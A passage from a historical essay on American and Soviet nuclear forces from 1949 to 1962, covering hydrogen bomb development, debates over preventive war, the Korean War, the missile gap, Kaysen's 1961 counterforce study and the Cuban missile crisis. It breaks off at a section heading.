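The expected length of the attack shrank accordingly. The war plan that the Harmon committee examined in 1949 allowed about thirty days for the bombing. In 1954 LeMay briefed a group of officers on what his bombers would do, and one listener came away with the impression that nearly all of Russia would be "a smoking, radiating ruin at the end of two hours", according to notes quoted in MacKenzie's *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion*.

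### What the Soviet Union could do

The Soviet Union at first made bombs one at a time. Holloway writes that it had enough plutonium for its second bomb on November 1, 1949, and for its third on December 28. Its main long-range bomber, the Tu-4, was a copy of the B-29 and could not reach most American cities and return. In August 1950 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) identified two ways the Soviet Union could strike the United States, by sending bombers on one-way flights or by hiding bombs in merchant ships bound for American harbors.

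A one-way flight was a real threat, since a government that expected to lose its bombers anyway might accept it. But each aircraft and crew could make only one such attack, and in the early 1950s the bombers would have had to get past American fighters without escorts. American officials still took the danger seriously. Truman publicly acknowledged in April 1951 that the country was vulnerable, and by early 1953 Eisenhower's advisers were debating how much damage a Soviet attack would do.

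American allies were in more immediate danger than the United States. The Soviet Union had no bases near the United States and no aircraft carriers, so it prioritized medium-range bombers, and later missiles, that could hit the American bases and carriers around its borders. Basing American bombers in Britain and Japan put them close to Soviet targets, but it also exposed both countries to Soviet attack. This threat to allies could make an American president hesitate, even though Soviet forces could barely strike cities like Chicago.

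### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission explosion to ignite a second stage in which light atoms fuse, and it can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. Truman announced on January 31, 1950, that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists had been studying the idea since at least 1947, so his announcement did not start their program.

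The United States tested a hydrogen device, called Mike, on November 1, 1952. It yielded 10 megatons, equivalent to ten million tons of TNT and more than twice the combined yield of all 170 American bombs of 1949. But Mike used liquid fuel that had to be kept extremely cold, and it was far too heavy for any aircraft. In early 1954, the United States stockpiled a few hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. That spring it tested solid-fuel devices in the Pacific, one of which yielded 15 megatons.

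In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that was small enough for an aircraft to carry and contained some thermonuclear fuel. It had no separate second stage, and most of its yield of about 400 kilotons came from fission. The United States had already tested a pure fission bomb of about 500 kilotons. On November 22, 1955, the Soviet Union tested its first two-stage bomb by dropping it from an aircraft.

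| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| First two-stage hydrogen test | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| First two-stage bomb that an aircraft could carry | early 1954 | November 1955 | under 2 years |
| First two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft | May 1956 | November 1955 | Soviet Union ahead by 6 months |

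The American lead in hydrogen bombs thus looks shorter as the measure gets closer to a usable weapon. The Soviet Union even had a deliverable hydrogen bomb first, if its bomb of August 1953 counts as one. But that overstates its position, because the 1953 design could not be scaled up to many megatons and the United States had far more bombers.

The hydrogen bomb also changed what a small force could do. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of a bomb's yield. If the 13.5-kiloton Hiroshima bomb destroyed buildings out to 7,000 feet, a 10-megaton bomb would do so out to

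7,000 × (10,000 / 13.5)^(1/3) ≈ 63,000 feet,

or about 12 miles. LeMay's crews had missed by nearly two miles in the mock attack on Dayton, and with a hydrogen bomb that error would hardly have mattered. The same was true of a Soviet crew with poor maps and little practice. In March 1954 Winston Churchill, then British prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower that four or five of the newest bombs would reportedly kill several million people in London. The United States gained more explosive power from the hydrogen bomb than the Soviet Union did, but the Soviet Union gained more from each bomber that got through.

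### The argument for war while the advantage lasted

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects its rival to be stronger later. It differs from a preemptive attack, which a state launches because it believes the enemy is about to strike. In January 1951 Walter Bedell Smith, the director of the CIA, told the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defense and foreign policy, that nuclear superiority was a wasting asset. He argued that it was best used before the Soviet stockpile grew so large that Moscow would risk an atomic war. According to Dingman, no one at the meeting objected.

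The reasoning can be set out as a comparison of costs. Let C₁ be the cost of a war now and C₂ the cost of a war later, let q be the chance that war will come later if nobody starts one now, and let s be the chance that a war now would remove the threat for good. Waiting then has an expected cost of qC₂. Attacking costs C₁ at once and leaves an expected cost of (1 − s)qC₂. Attacking is cheaper only if

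C₁ < s × q × C₂.

Suppose that a later war would be ten times as destructive as one fought now, and that an attack now had an even chance of ending the threat. By the formula, attacking would be better if the chance of a later war were 30 percent, but waiting would be better if it were 10 percent. People who thought war with the Soviet Union was almost certain could therefore reach, by ordinary reasoning, the shocking conclusion that the United States should attack first. The formula leaves out whether it is right to kill millions of people to avert a war that may never happen.

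*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Defense Department, names Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among those who voiced the logic of striking early while the monopoly lasted. Russell wanted the western powers to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, so he was urging an ultimatum more than an attack. The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the American government on weapons, favored an early strike.

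Support for preventive war was more organized in the military. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes how the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini atoll recommended in December 1947 redefining aggression so that American forces could attack a potential enemy before it did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to Truman with those paragraphs bracketed and told him the choice was political and therefore his. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught that destroying an enemy's bombers before they took off was self-defense. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterward, Anderson recommended a preventive war to a reporter, and Vandenberg removed him from his post.

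Support for preventive war continued in the air force after Anderson's dismissal. Redman's *Winged Defiance* (2012) finds it in commanders' conferences and student essays for several more years. With the backing of air force headquarters, the Air War College produced a preventive war strategy called Project Control, which stalled at the State Department in 1954. Redman treats the episode as insubordination by an influential circle whose view had only minority support in government and among the public.

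In his 1988 article *A "Wasting Asset"*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg used declassified records to show that officials well beyond the air force took preventive war seriously until late 1954. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, a review forum for diplomatic historians, he thought the impulse toward it was much stronger than many scholars had believed. In September 1953, Eisenhower wrote in a memorandum to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, that if the arms race became unbearable, the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations was to begin a war at the best moment. He was weighing a possibility and gave no order, but the memorandum makes it hard to dismiss preventive war as a fringe idea.

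### Why both presidents declined

In his memoirs, Truman wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was projecting a later policy of deterrence onto the late 1940s, when American planners had been thinking mainly about how to win. Truman's government still had practical reasons for restraint at the time. In NSC-68, Nitze's team rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. Like the Harmon committee, they also doubted that bombing would force a surrender or stop the Soviet army.

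In terms of the formula, the United States could not count on a high s or a low C₁. While the Soviet Union had no bombs, the United States could not deliver enough of its own to win quickly. By 1954 a much stronger American bombing force could devastate the Soviet Union in hours, which improved the odds of destroying Soviet industry. But by then the Soviet Union had perhaps 150 bombs, and bombers that could reach Britain, western Europe and Japan, so it could devastate American allies in return. In either period, a war might have done relatively little damage to the United States itself, but its allies would have suffered heavily.

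Eisenhower gave this considerable weight. In May 1953 the vice president, Richard Nixon, suggested that drastic action in Korea might be better now than later, when the Soviet Union would have more bombs. Eisenhower set the idea aside and said at the same meeting that the United States desperately needed its European allies. He also thought the Soviet leaders were unlikely to start a war, because doing so would risk their hold on power. That amounts to a low q. He told a press conference in 1954 that there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else" against preventive war, and his government formally ruled it out later that year.

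The American lead in bombs grew every year in this period, and American bombers became far better able to reach their targets, so "wasting asset" is in some ways a misleading name for the American advantage. But the United States was losing the ability to fight a nuclear war without suffering nuclear attacks on its own cities or those of its allies.

### What superiority obtained in Korea

When the Korean War began, the United States had roughly sixty times as many atomic bombs as the Soviet Union, and North Korea had none, but the American advantage did not prevent the invasion. In September 1949, four weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, the Soviet leadership had told Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, not to attack. Stalin changed his mind in January 1950. Holloway thinks the communist victory in China mattered more to him than the Soviet bomb; he had only two or three bombs at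 the time. American signals may also have influenced him. On January 12 Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, had publicly left Korea outside the line that the United States promised to defend.

Truman sent bombers abroad three times during the Korean War. In July 1950 he sent B-29s to Britain with every part of their atomic bombs except the nuclear cores. Acheson hoped to impress the British as much as the Soviets. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, agreed on condition that both governments present the flight as routine. At the end of the month Truman sent ten more to Guam, again without cores, and someone, probably Acheson, told the *New York Times*. China did not invade Taiwan, as Washington had feared it would. But it moved some of its best units toward Korea and began preparing them in August, while the bombers were in the Pacific.

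In November Chinese troops drove back the American-led United Nations (UN) forces. Truman told reporters that the use of atomic weapons was under active consideration, and Attlee flew to Washington in alarm. The United States moved no bombers this time. Military planners had concluded that the bomb was worth using in Korea only to prevent a disaster or cover a retreat. Korea had few good targets, enemy troops could disperse, and a bomb dropped near the front might kill UN soldiers. When an official called the bomb America's "political ace", Acheson replied that it was a political liability that would frighten allies without worrying the Soviets.

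Truman made his most serious move in April 1951, when he transferred nine complete atomic bombs to the air force and sent them with B-29s to Guam. They were the first the United States had sent abroad since 1945. He acted because American commanders feared air attacks from China and a Soviet move against Japan. Dingman finds that Truman also had a domestic motive. He was about to dismiss Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, who wanted to widen the war, and the deployment helped win the Joint Chiefs' support. The Chinese then launched their largest offensive so far. That offensive and a second one failed, and armistice talks opened in July. Dingman thinks those defeats did much more than the bombers to change Chinese strategy, and it is unclear whether Chinese leaders even knew the bombs were on Guam.

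The best-known claim for nuclear pressure is Dulles's 1956 statement that he had sent China an "unmistakable warning" in 1953, during the Korean War, and that it had probably worked. The minutes and cables that Dingman examined cast doubt on this. When Dulles met Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, in May 1953, he said that the fighting might spread if the talks failed, but he did not mention nuclear weapons. Nehru raised the danger again the next day, and Dulles let the subject drop. The Joint Chiefs' plan for nuclear attacks needed a year of preparation. China had already made its main concession, on the return of prisoners, on March 30, seven weeks before Dulles spoke to Nehru.

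Holloway gives the threats somewhat more substance. He writes that Eisenhower's government dropped hints and sent weapons to Guam. Dingman found that Eisenhower approved an overseas deployment in June but that nobody carried it out before the armistice of July 27. Both historians doubt that threats ended the war. Holloway considers Stalin's death on March 5 the key event. Rosemary Foot, in a separate study of the war's end, was also skeptical of Dulles's claim. China may still have feared that a new president would expand the war, but we cannot determine from American documents what its leaders thought.

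In the Korean War, the danger each president saw at the time explains his conduct better than the size of his stockpile. Truman made the more serious nuclear deployment when the United States had about 400 bombs, and Eisenhower acted more cautiously when it had over a thousand. This fits poorly with Trachtenberg's argument that American leaders avoided confrontation in 1950 and 1951, when rearmament had barely begun, and became bolder as their forces grew. His argument does seem right about private discussion, since Eisenhower was more willing than Truman to consider using the bomb.

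The American bomb may have helped to keep the Korean War limited. The Soviet Union did not openly enter it, and the air attacks from outside Korea that Truman feared never came. But Stalin had his own reasons to avoid a larger war, and the small Soviet arsenal seems to have weakened the American threat against China, even though the Soviet Union had almost no means of reaching America. When Chinese leaders debated whether to intervene in 1950, opponents feared that the United States would use the bomb. Supporters answered that China's alliance with the Soviet Union, which now also had the bomb, would deter the Americans.

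Eisenhower nonetheless concluded that nuclear threats had worked in Korea. In October 1953 he adopted a policy called the New Look, which relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter attacks and save money on conventional forces. He made such a threat in March 1955, when China was shelling islands held by the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan. The Chinese soon offered to talk, and the Nationalists kept the main islands. But Holloway thinks Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, cared more about making a political point than seizing territory, so it is uncertain how much the threat achieved.

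In July 1955 Eisenhower met the Soviet leaders at Geneva and told them that a country using modern weapons risked destroying itself. The United States then had about twelve times as many bombs as the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Soviet Communist Party, recalled going home encouraged, because he had realized that "our enemies probably feared us as much as we feared them".

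## 1957 to 1961, when the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile and the United States built more

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957, fifteen months before an American one flew its full range. It then deployed so few that by the end of 1961 the United States had nearly six times as many. For most of that period, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was ahead or soon would be. Khrushchev encouraged that belief while he pressed the western powers to give up their position in Berlin. In September 1961 the American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet missile force was tiny, and a White House aide sketched a surprise attack that might destroy it along with the Soviet bombers. President John F. Kennedy, who had taken office that January, never adopted the plan, although the balance of forces was heavily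 in his favor.

### The first missile and the larger force

The Soviet missile was the R-7. In October 1957 a version of it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, but the R-7 was a poor weapon. It burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, and the oxygen boiled away so fast that crews could not keep a missile fueled for long. In September 1961 General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave Kennedy a report on how quickly Soviet crews could launch. According to the figures in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001), a crew on alert with warm equipment needed 5 to 10 minutes to launch a fueled missile and 15 to 30 minutes to launch an empty one. A crew on routine standby with cold equipment could take up to three hours, long enough for a surprise attack to destroy the missile on its pad.

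The Soviet launch pads were few and "soft", meaning unprotected against blast. American intelligence agencies described them in a joint estimate of September 21, 1961, published as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The agencies thought the missile was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy on a large scale. They believed Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to field only a handful and hurry a smaller successor, which would probably not be ready until late 1962.

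The American Atlas also used liquid oxygen, and its first launchers were exposed too. But the United States built many more missiles than the Soviet Union did. The air force put its first Atlas on alert in California on October 31, 1959. Norris and Cochran list 30 missiles of that model at full strength and another 27 of an improved model that entered service in 1961, for a total of 57 by the end of that year. Their Soviet figures imply two ICBMs at the end of 1960 and roughly ten a year later, if Soviet bombers carried about as many weapons each in 1961 as in the years before and after.

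The American Prospect (1994) reports that the United States had 185 ICBMs in 1961, but that figure seems to include other missiles. Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, counted 189 ballistic missiles that would be available over the next eight or nine months. Of these, 80 were submarine-launched Polaris missiles, 30 were intermediate-range Jupiters, and 21 were Titans that did not enter service until April 1962.

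### The missile gap

The "missile gap" was the lead in ICBMs that many Americans thought the Soviet Union had or would soon have. The CIA memorandum *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (May 1961) records what each agency had forecast in 1960. The table compares those forecasts with the estimates of September 1961.

| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
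|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 (in September) | 75 to 125 |

The CIA's forecast for 1961 was thus at least six times too high. Analysts had been guessing what the Soviet Union would choose to build, with little evidence of what it was building. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the country from 1956 until May 1960, when Soviet forces shot one down and the flights ended. According to the military writer Gresham, the estimates became a credible basis for policy only with the CORONA photographic satellites and other new sources. In an earlier estimate, published as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the analysts had warned that their forecasts were "highly tentative", but this was overlooked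 in the political argument that followed.

By September 1961 the agencies had identified five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes. Two of these, at Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, were in places they had not suspected, while many of the places they had suspected held no missiles. The air force dissented from the new estimate. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, told Kennedy on September 20 that the United States had usable photographs of only 10 percent of the Soviet Union. Analysts had found 20 launch pads in that tenth, he said, so there might be many times more elsewhere. Lemnitzer disputed both the figure and the conclusion. The agencies claimed good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Both figures could be roughly right, since much of the country was unsuitable for the big missiles. But Power's inference was sound only if the photographed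 areas were typical of the rest, and analysts had been searching the most likely places first.

Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in missiles. Kaysen, who joined the White House staff the following spring, later said in an interview for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Kennedy's advisers soon found that the gap "had the other sign", meaning that the United States was ahead.

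The mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead nonetheless helped to enlarge the American lead in missiles. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, recommended building 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 36 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each. Kaysen and Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, calculated that 500 or 600 Minutemen and perhaps half to two-thirds of the submarines would be enough. Kennedy accepted McNamara's recommendation. Kaysen thought that McNamara had to take account of what Kennedy and other Democrats had said in the campaign, and of an air force that wanted far more missiles and did not accept the lower estimates.

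### Khrushchev and Berlin

In November 1958 Khrushchev threatened to sign a separate peace treaty with communist East Germany that would end the western powers' right to keep troops in West Berlin. He set a six-month deadline but let it pass when the western powers agreed to talks. Meanwhile, he boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

Khrushchev had almost no ICBMs, but he could strike Western Europe with shorter-range missiles. In their September 1961 estimate, the agencies credited the Soviet Union with 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 or 1,100 nautical miles, most of them aimed at Western Europe. They concluded that Soviet claims of greatly increased striking power rested mainly on these weapons. Khrushchev could therefore make credible threats against London or Bonn while exaggerating what he could do to New York. Soviet secrecy made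 the exaggeration hard for American officials to disprove.

Berlin's location gave Khrushchev another advantage, unrelated to intercontinental missiles. The western garrison numbered a few thousand troops, and Kaysen thought the nearby Soviet army could have overrun the city in days. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, the Nitze biography, nearly everyone in Kennedy's administration expected Khrushchev to retaliate in Berlin if the United States invaded Cuba. That expectation was one reason Kennedy hesitated over air support for the Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961, when American-backed exiles tried and failed to overthrow Cuba's new government.

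Khrushchev renewed his demand when he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, this time with a deadline in December. On July 20 Kennedy and the National Security Council heard a briefing on the likely results of a nuclear war. The study group that prepared it at first projected that the United States would prevail, but its final report described a nuclear stalemate. According to the National Security Archive's *And We Call Ourselves the Human Race* (2014), its title quotes Kennedy's comment on the likely death tolls.

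Later that month Kennedy asked for another $3.2 billion in military spending, but he did not follow Acheson and Nitze's advice to declare a national emergency. In August the East German government closed the border inside Berlin and began to build the wall. On September 6 the acting head of the CIA reported that the Soviet Union was taking steps to display its military strength and its readiness to use it (Cabell, in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 6*).

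### The first-strike study of September 1961

Kennedy's plans called for increasingly large ground attacks if Soviet forces blocked the roads to Berlin. Kaysen asked what the United States would do if those attacks failed. The only plan for general war was SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, in force since April. With an hour's warning, American and allied forces would launch nearly 900 aircraft and missiles carrying almost 1,500 nuclear weapons. With 28 hours' warning, they could launch about 2,300, carrying 3,423 weapons, against 1,077 aim points in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union then had about 450 long-range weapons, according to Norris and Cochran's figures.

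SIOP-62 had sixteen "options", but they differed mainly in how long the forces had to get ready. Planners had put airfields, missile sites and cities in one list, and the plan included attacking China even if it was not in the war. The planners estimated that the full attack would kill 54 percent of the Soviet population in the first three days. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) adds an estimated 104 million deaths in China and 2.3 million in Poland. Kaysen doubted that any president would order this attack in response to East German and Soviet troops turning back three American divisions. He also thought such a large launch would certainly alert Soviet commanders, who would then fire at American and European cities.

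He proposed a much smaller attack. It was to destroy the Soviet forces that could reach the United States before they could take off or launch, and to spare the cities. He listed 88 aim points:

- 46 home bases for long-range and medium bombers
- 26 staging bases, where bombers would stop on the way to the United States
- 16 points at ICBM sites, allowing for as many as eight sites with two points each

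The attack on the staging bases could come an hour later, which left 62 points for the first wave. Kaysen assumed that 21 bombers could each hit two points that lay close together, so the first wave needed 62 − 21 = 41 bombers. He allowed for a quarter of the bombers sent to turn back or crash on the way, which raised the number to 41 / 0.75, or about 55. They would cross the Soviet border at many different places, flying low to avoid radar, and drop all their bombs within fifteen minutes. He ruled out using missiles in the first wave because they were unreliable and hard to coordinate, and their accuracy was uncertain.

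The United States would hold back most of its weapons. Kennedy would tell Khrushchev that American forces had hit only military targets and that many more bombers were on their way. Soviet cities would survive, he would say, if Khrushchev spared American ones and accepted reasonable terms. The attack's success therefore depended on Khrushchev's choices as well as on American bombing.

| Attack | Soviet deaths | American deaths |
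|---|---|---|
| SIOP-62, full force | more than half the population | at least 16 million |
| Kaysen's first wave | probably about 500,000, perhaps up to 1 million | few or none if everything worked; 5 to 13 million if a few megatons hit cities; many more if the raid failed |

The main difficulty was that New York and Chicago held so many people that a few large bombs could kill millions. Under one set of assumptions, Kaysen estimated the explosive power of the whole Soviet long-range force at about 1,644 megatons. If an American attack had destroyed 99 percent of that, about 16 megatons would have survived. American air defenses might have stopped some of the remaining force, but two or three bombers that got through could have killed more Americans than all the country's previous wars combined.

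Destroying 99 percent would also have been very hard. The SIOP planners, who assigned several weapons to many targets, expected at least one weapon to explode on 87 percent of the aim points. At that rate, about eight of Kaysen's 62 first-wave targets would have escaped. Surprise might have improved the odds, but even if each target had an independent 99 percent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all 62 would have been 0.99⁶², or 54 percent. Kaysen acknowledged that there might also be undiscovered sites, bombers already in the air, and missile submarines at sea.

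Western Europe would have been worse off. The medium-range missiles aimed at it accounted for 25 more aim points, and Kaysen left them out of the first wave to keep the raid small. He suggested hitting them immediately afterward with fighters and carrier aircraft, or deterring their use by threatening Soviet cities. But the missile crews could probably launch everything that was ready at a site within a few minutes. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*, General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, forwarded questions for Power to answer, including whether adding these targets would enlarge the attack so much that it lost surprise.

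### Why nobody adopted it

Taylor gave Kennedy a summary of the study on September 19. Kennedy met Power the next day, but the brief record of the meeting, in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, contains no discussion of Kaysen's plan. Power said that the danger of a Soviet surprise attack was greatest then and in the coming year. He thought that if general war was inevitable, the United States should strike first, presumably after it had located the essential targets. Kennedy asked how long the Soviet Union needed to launch its missiles, and the answer was between five minutes and three hours. Kaysen's raid might therefore succeed against crews on routine standby, but it would probably fail in a Berlin crisis, the occasion he had designed it for, because the crews would be on alert.

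Lemnitzer replied on October 11 that SIOP-62 was far better than any earlier plan. He accepted that a president needed more flexibility but argued that American forces were too vulnerable to hold back in a war. Burr reads this as a tacit rejection, which left Kennedy with no alternative to the massive attack. McNamara had already considered building a force that could disarm the Soviet Union later in the decade. In a draft memorandum of September 23 he called this "almost certainly infeasible", because the United States could not destroy missile submarines at sea or enough of a large force of protected and scattered ICBMs. He also expected the attempt to provoke an arms race.

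Many military planners judged the outcome of a war differently. Kaysen complained that they defined victory as coming out relatively ahead, so that if the United States lost 30 percent of its people and the communist countries lost 60 percent, the United States would somehow have won. By that standard, a seven-to-one advantage in long-range weapons was very valuable. It seemed much less useful to Kennedy's advisers, who looked at how many Americans would die.

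Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, and Marcus Raskin, an aide whom Kaysen called the "house critic", later said they had opposed Kaysen's making the plan at all. Kaysen conceded that having a plan might be the first step toward using it, but he pointed out that a government that had only a plan for an enormous attack might carry that one out. He called his calculation very crude and said he had never thought it a good idea to carry out the attack. By 1986 he was not sure there was any sensible way to fight a small nuclear war.

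His study also described a danger in SIOP-62 that numerical superiority did not remove. If Kennedy launched the alert bombers on a false alarm and recalled them, those that returned would need about eight hours before they could fly again, leaving the United States weaker in the meantime. Officials might therefore refuse to believe that an alarm was false once the bombers had left.

### Gilpatric's speech and the end of the deadline

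On October 21, 1961, in a speech Kennedy had approved, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric told business leaders in Virginia that the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union. Time's *Our Real Strength* prints long excerpts. Gilpatric listed 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers that could refuel in the air, and tens of thousands of short- and long-range vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. He did not disclose how few ICBMs the Soviet Union had, but he said the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to accept Soviet boasts about them.

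Gilpatric said that after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could still strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. He did not say that the United States could disarm the Soviet Union. He also admitted that nuclear weapons were not enough, because if the United States relied on them alone, a small Soviet move might force it to choose between general war and retreat. For that reason, Kennedy had called up some 150,000 reservists and reinforced the western garrisons.

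The speech cannot have made Khrushchev drop his December deadline, because he had dropped it four days earlier, at the Communist Party congress on October 17. But Khrushchev had always known how few missiles he had, so American superiority could have influenced him before Gilpatric announced it. Nitze, now an assistant secretary of defense, believed that superior American forces would make the Soviet Union back down. In July he had told the Soviet ambassador that it was not hard to calculate what thousands of megatons would do to Russia. Burr thinks Khrushchev was probably uneasy about the danger of war, which is consistent with Nitze's view.

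American nuclear superiority does not easily explain Khrushchev's retreat in October 1961, because the United States had been superior throughout the Berlin crisis. Khrushchev began the crisis in 1958, when he had no deployed ICBMs, and renewed it in 1961. His retreat is easier to explain by what had changed since June. Kennedy had shown, by spending money and calling up troops, that he would not leave Berlin. He made that choice in July, before the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missiles, although his advisers already doubted the missile gap. The two leaders had also begun a private correspondence about a settlement.

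The wall may have mattered as much as American resolve. More than two million East Germans had left for the West since 1949, most of the later ones through Berlin, and Khrushchev was worried about East Germany's future. Once the wall stopped the exodus, he had less need of a treaty. Kennedy did not use force to remove it. Each side kept what it cared about most without having to test the other's willingness to fight a nuclear war.

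Nuclear weapons probably still helped to protect West Berlin. The western garrison could not have held the city against a determined attack, but Khrushchev had to consider that an attack might lead to the destruction of Soviet cities. A much smaller American force could have posed the same threat, so the size of the American lead probably made little difference.

After Gilpatric's speech, Khrushchev could no longer gain much by pretending to be ahead. He was still short of missiles that could reach the United States, and the following year he tried to make up for it by sending some of his many shorter-range missiles to Cuba.

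## The Cuban missile crisis of 1962

In October 1962 the United States had seven to eleven times as many nuclear weapons that could reach its rival's territory as the Soviet Union did. That month American officials discovered that Khrushchev was secretly putting missiles in Cuba, and less than two weeks later he agreed to remove them. People who think numerical superiority gives a state power over its rivals often cite the crisis as their best case. American superiority probably helped to cause the crisis, because Khrushchev was looking for a quick way to catch up. There is little sign that this superiority gave Kennedy confidence. It may have added to Khrushchev's fear of war, but he also faced much stronger American conventional forces around Cuba, and Kennedy secretly made a concession in return for the missiles' removal.

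An American U-2 photographed the missile sites on October 14, and Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. He debated what to do with his advisers in the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm). On October 22 he revealed the missiles on television and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to keep more weapons from reaching Cuba. Khrushchev wrote to him privately on October 26 and offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade. The next day Khrushchev sent a second, public letter, which also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. This letter threw the ExComm into confusion, according to the notes to the *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*. On October 28 Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove the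 Jupiters.

### The forces on each side

*The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris, 2012) counts the nuclear weapons that each side could have used during the crisis. Most of the American figures in the table are for the peak of the alert in early November.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 182 | 42 |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 112, on 7 submarines | none counted |
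| Strategic bombers | 1,479 | 160 |
| Shorter-range missiles based near the rival | 105, in Britain, Italy and Turkey | 36, in Cuba |
| Weapons able to reach the rival's homeland | about 3,500 | 300 to 320, without those in Cuba |

During the crisis, Strategic Air Command more than doubled the number of nuclear weapons it had ready, from 1,422 on October 19 to 2,952 on November 4. By then it had spent eleven days at DEFCON 2, the alert level one step short of war. Submarines, aircraft carriers and bases in Europe and Asia supplied about 500 more weapons.

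Sources disagree about how many Soviet weapons could have reached the United States. Norris counts 42 ICBM warheads and about 270 weapons on bombers. Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962* also gives a total of about 300. But an older count by Norris and Cochran gives 497 for the end of the year, about 185 more than Norris's total. Most of the difference comes from the bombers. The older count puts 392 weapons on 138 aircraft, nearly three each, while Norris's newer count puts 270 on 160, fewer than two each. The older count also includes submarine missiles, about 69 of them if each Soviet ICBM carried one warhead.

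Norris left out the submarines because none that carried missiles played a part in the crisis. Their missiles had such short ranges that the submarines would have had to come within 350 nautical miles of a target, and the diesel submarines of the main class had to surface for 15 to 20 minutes to fire. The lower total is therefore probably closer to what the Soviet Union could deploy in October 1962. It gives the United States an advantage of about 11 to 1, and the higher total gives 7 to 1. General Anatoly Gribkov, who knew the Soviet plans for Cuba well, recalled that Khrushchev and his military advisers believed they were behind by about 17 to 1.

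Even 300 may overstate the number that would have arrived. Norris thinks that American and Canadian fighters, many of them armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles, would probably have stopped every Soviet bomber, leaving the 42 ICBMs. Six were R-7s, which he says took twenty hours to prepare, far longer than American intelligence had assumed in 1961. The other 36 were newer R-16s. Of these, 26 were in protected silos, and crews could launch them within 5 to 15 minutes.

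### What the missiles in Cuba would have added

Khrushchev planned to send 80 missiles and 40 launchers to Cuba. Forty-eight of the missiles were R-12s, which had a range of 1,300 miles and could have hit Washington about 13 minutes after launch. They could reach 38 percent of the American B-52 bomber bases and 8 percent of the Atlas missiles. The other 32 were R-14s, which had a range of 2,800 miles and could have reached all the B-52 bases and Atlas missiles. By the time the blockade began, 42 R-12s had arrived, six of them for training only, but no R-14s.

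Forty launchers in Cuba would have nearly doubled the number of missiles the Soviet Union could fire at the United States in a first salvo. Portland State University's summary, based on the recollections of McNamara and Raymond Garthoff, an official who advised the ExComm, suggests that a Soviet first strike could then in theory have destroyed 80 to 85 percent of American strategic weapons. But at least 525 of the 3,500 American weapons would have survived, more than the whole Soviet long-range force by either count. If all 80 missiles had arrived in Cuba, the American advantage would have fallen only from 11-to-1 to about 9-to-1. The missiles would have made the Soviet Union much more dangerous to the United States, but the Soviet Union would still have had no prospect of escaping retaliation.

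Few of the missiles were ready in time. When Kennedy spoke on October 22, Soviet crews had not fueled any missile or fitted one with a warhead. Their commander later said that only six to eight launchers were operational on October 28. American analysts had expected faster progress, and the CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* warned that 32 missiles could be ready within a week. Even six were a serious threat, since Norris estimated that a one-megaton explosion at an American city would have killed hundreds of thousands of people.

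### Why Khrushchev sent them

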